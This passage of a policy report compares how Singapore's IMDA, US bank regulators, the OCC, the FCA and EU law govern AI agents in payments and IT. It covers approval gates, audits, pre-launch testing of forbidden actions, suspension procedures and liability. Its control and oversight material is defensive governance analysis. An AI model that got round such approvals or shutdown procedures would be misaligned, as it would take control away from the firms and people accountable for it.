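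The framework starts with limiting risk. Before building anything, a company should ask how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, what data and outside systems the agent could reach, and how freely it would choose its own steps. The company should then restrict the agent's tools and access, or use an ordinary program if that would do. The next steps are naming accountable people, then adding technical controls and testing, and finally training the staff who work with the agent. This order makes sense because people don't have to supervise the agent in systems it can't reach.

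IMDA accepts that people can't watch every action once a company runs agents at scale. It recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regular audits of the approvers, including how often they overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that launched with few security controls, it prefers approvals that the system enforces over instructions in a prompt, which the agent may forget. It also advises companies to attempt forbidden actions before launch to see whether the restrictions hold.

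One case in the framework combines bounded use with exclusion. Dayos, a company that sells automation software, replaced its own IT help desk system with an agent. Dayos first scored each kind of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether the action was reversible, and whether a person could realistically review it.

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent alone. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
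- About 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, go to the agent for diagnosis. An engineer must approve the fix.
- The remaining 10%, such as security changes and releases of live software, are off limits to the agent.

Dayos says it will reconsider the last group as safeguards improve and are shown to work in use. It reports saving $121,000 a year on licences but gives no error rate, so the case shows how a company can divide the work but not how well that arrangement performs.

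By the same questions, a clerk might need to approve all 400 of the payments agent's daily payments, because bank transfers are hard to recall. If the bank held the payments until five o'clock, though, the company could defend letting the agent make the ordinary ones without approval.

### US bank supervisors

A bank that used such an agent would also answer to its supervisors. In April 2026 the three main US federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a quantitative model that is wrong or misused. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, leaves out generative and agentic AI, giving only the reason that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". An opinion article in American Banker argues that the regulators left these tools out because the technology changes too quickly for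 any fixed framework, not because the tools need no governance.

The guidance also excludes software that only follows fixed rules. If a bank ran a payments agent behind a £10,000 execution check, the guidance would cover neither the agent nor the check.

The guidance excludes agents, but this removed no binding duty because the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. Banks must still meet general expectations on technology, cybersecurity and outside suppliers. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) identifies these expectations as the main source of AI supervision for now. Brokers are subject to a firmer requirement, the market access rule that Knight Capital broke, which also covers orders from agents.

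Examiners had begun asking about agents by the autumn. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, says the three regulators wanted to know what limits banks placed on agents, how they monitored and approved agents' actions, whether they could audit decisions, and how they would shut an agent down.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence", which covers generative and agentic AI in areas such as payments, credit decisions and fraud detection. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the considerations include defining what each system may do, restricting its permissions, and requiring human approval for consequential decisions. Banks should also consider keeping enough records to reconstruct significant actions, and having procedures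 to suspend a system and reverse harmful actions.

The framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises banks on AI contracts, notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and that examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bank would still be wise to have an answer when an examiner asks how it would stop its agent.

The April bulletin also promised a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on banks' use of AI, including agents. That joint request does not seem to have appeared by early December. In late November one of the three regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, published its own request about examinations of banks' computer systems, as FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports. The FDIC's request mentions agentic AI and asks how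 examiners can tell unsafe adoption from well-controlled experiments, but it is much narrower than the promised one.

### Who answers for an agent's acts

None of these regimes holds the agent responsible. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told firms in November 2026 that they and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the AI or bought it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Spain's data protection authority took a similar view of personal data in February, according to Nannini and colleagues. The organisation that deploys an agent and decides why the data is processed remains responsible, even if the agent handles the data by itself.

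If the payments agent sends a thief the £2,480 that the company owes the printing firm, the company still owes the firm that amount. The company can try to recover the money from the thief, or from the agent's vendor if its contract with the vendor allows it.

Inside the company, blame may fall on the clerk who approved the payment. According to a legal analysis of Article 14 cited by Nannini and colleagues, overseers like the clerk may become a "liability sponge" for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

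Vendors bear more of the responsibility when the system is high-risk. The July amendment requires written agreements between the provider and its suppliers of models, tools and components, and sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches. The payments agent isn't high-risk, so the company would have to negotiate such terms itself. Injured people may have a claim under the EU's revised product liability law, which counts stand-alone software as a product.

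Insurance may not fill the gap. Nannini and colleagues describe traditional insurers pulling back from AI coverage through broad exclusions, and an American Banker article cites a report that found significant gaps in standard policies. The report also found that US lawsuits over generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. The increase is a poor measure of how often such systems cause harm, since few people used them in 2021.

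The other party to a transaction can also refuse to deal with an agent. The FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs, and what they might be liable for if they do. If the company's bank refused such payments, the company could not use its payments agent, even though no law banned it.

| Regime | What must be limited | What must be recorded | Who may stop the agent | Who answers for harm | Does it bind? |
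|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk, down to an acceptable level; openings for misuse | Events, automatically, over the system's life | The people who oversee it | Provider and deployer, each for its own duties; other laws govern compensation | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Singapore's framework | Tools, access and autonomy, before launch | The agent's actions, in a form that people can trace | People at approval points | The organisation that deploys the agent | No |
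| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Nothing specific to agents, which it leaves out | Nothing specific to agents | Not covered | The bank, under general rules | No |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Permitted uses and permissions | Enough to reconstruct significant actions | The bank, through its own suspension procedures | The bank | No; it guides examiners |

The only binding regime in the table does not treat the payments agent as high-risk, and the ones that best describe its dangers are voluntary or written for bank examiners. None of the four sets a maximum error rate for agents. The company would have to set one itself, or a bank or insurer would have to require one as a condition of doing business with it.
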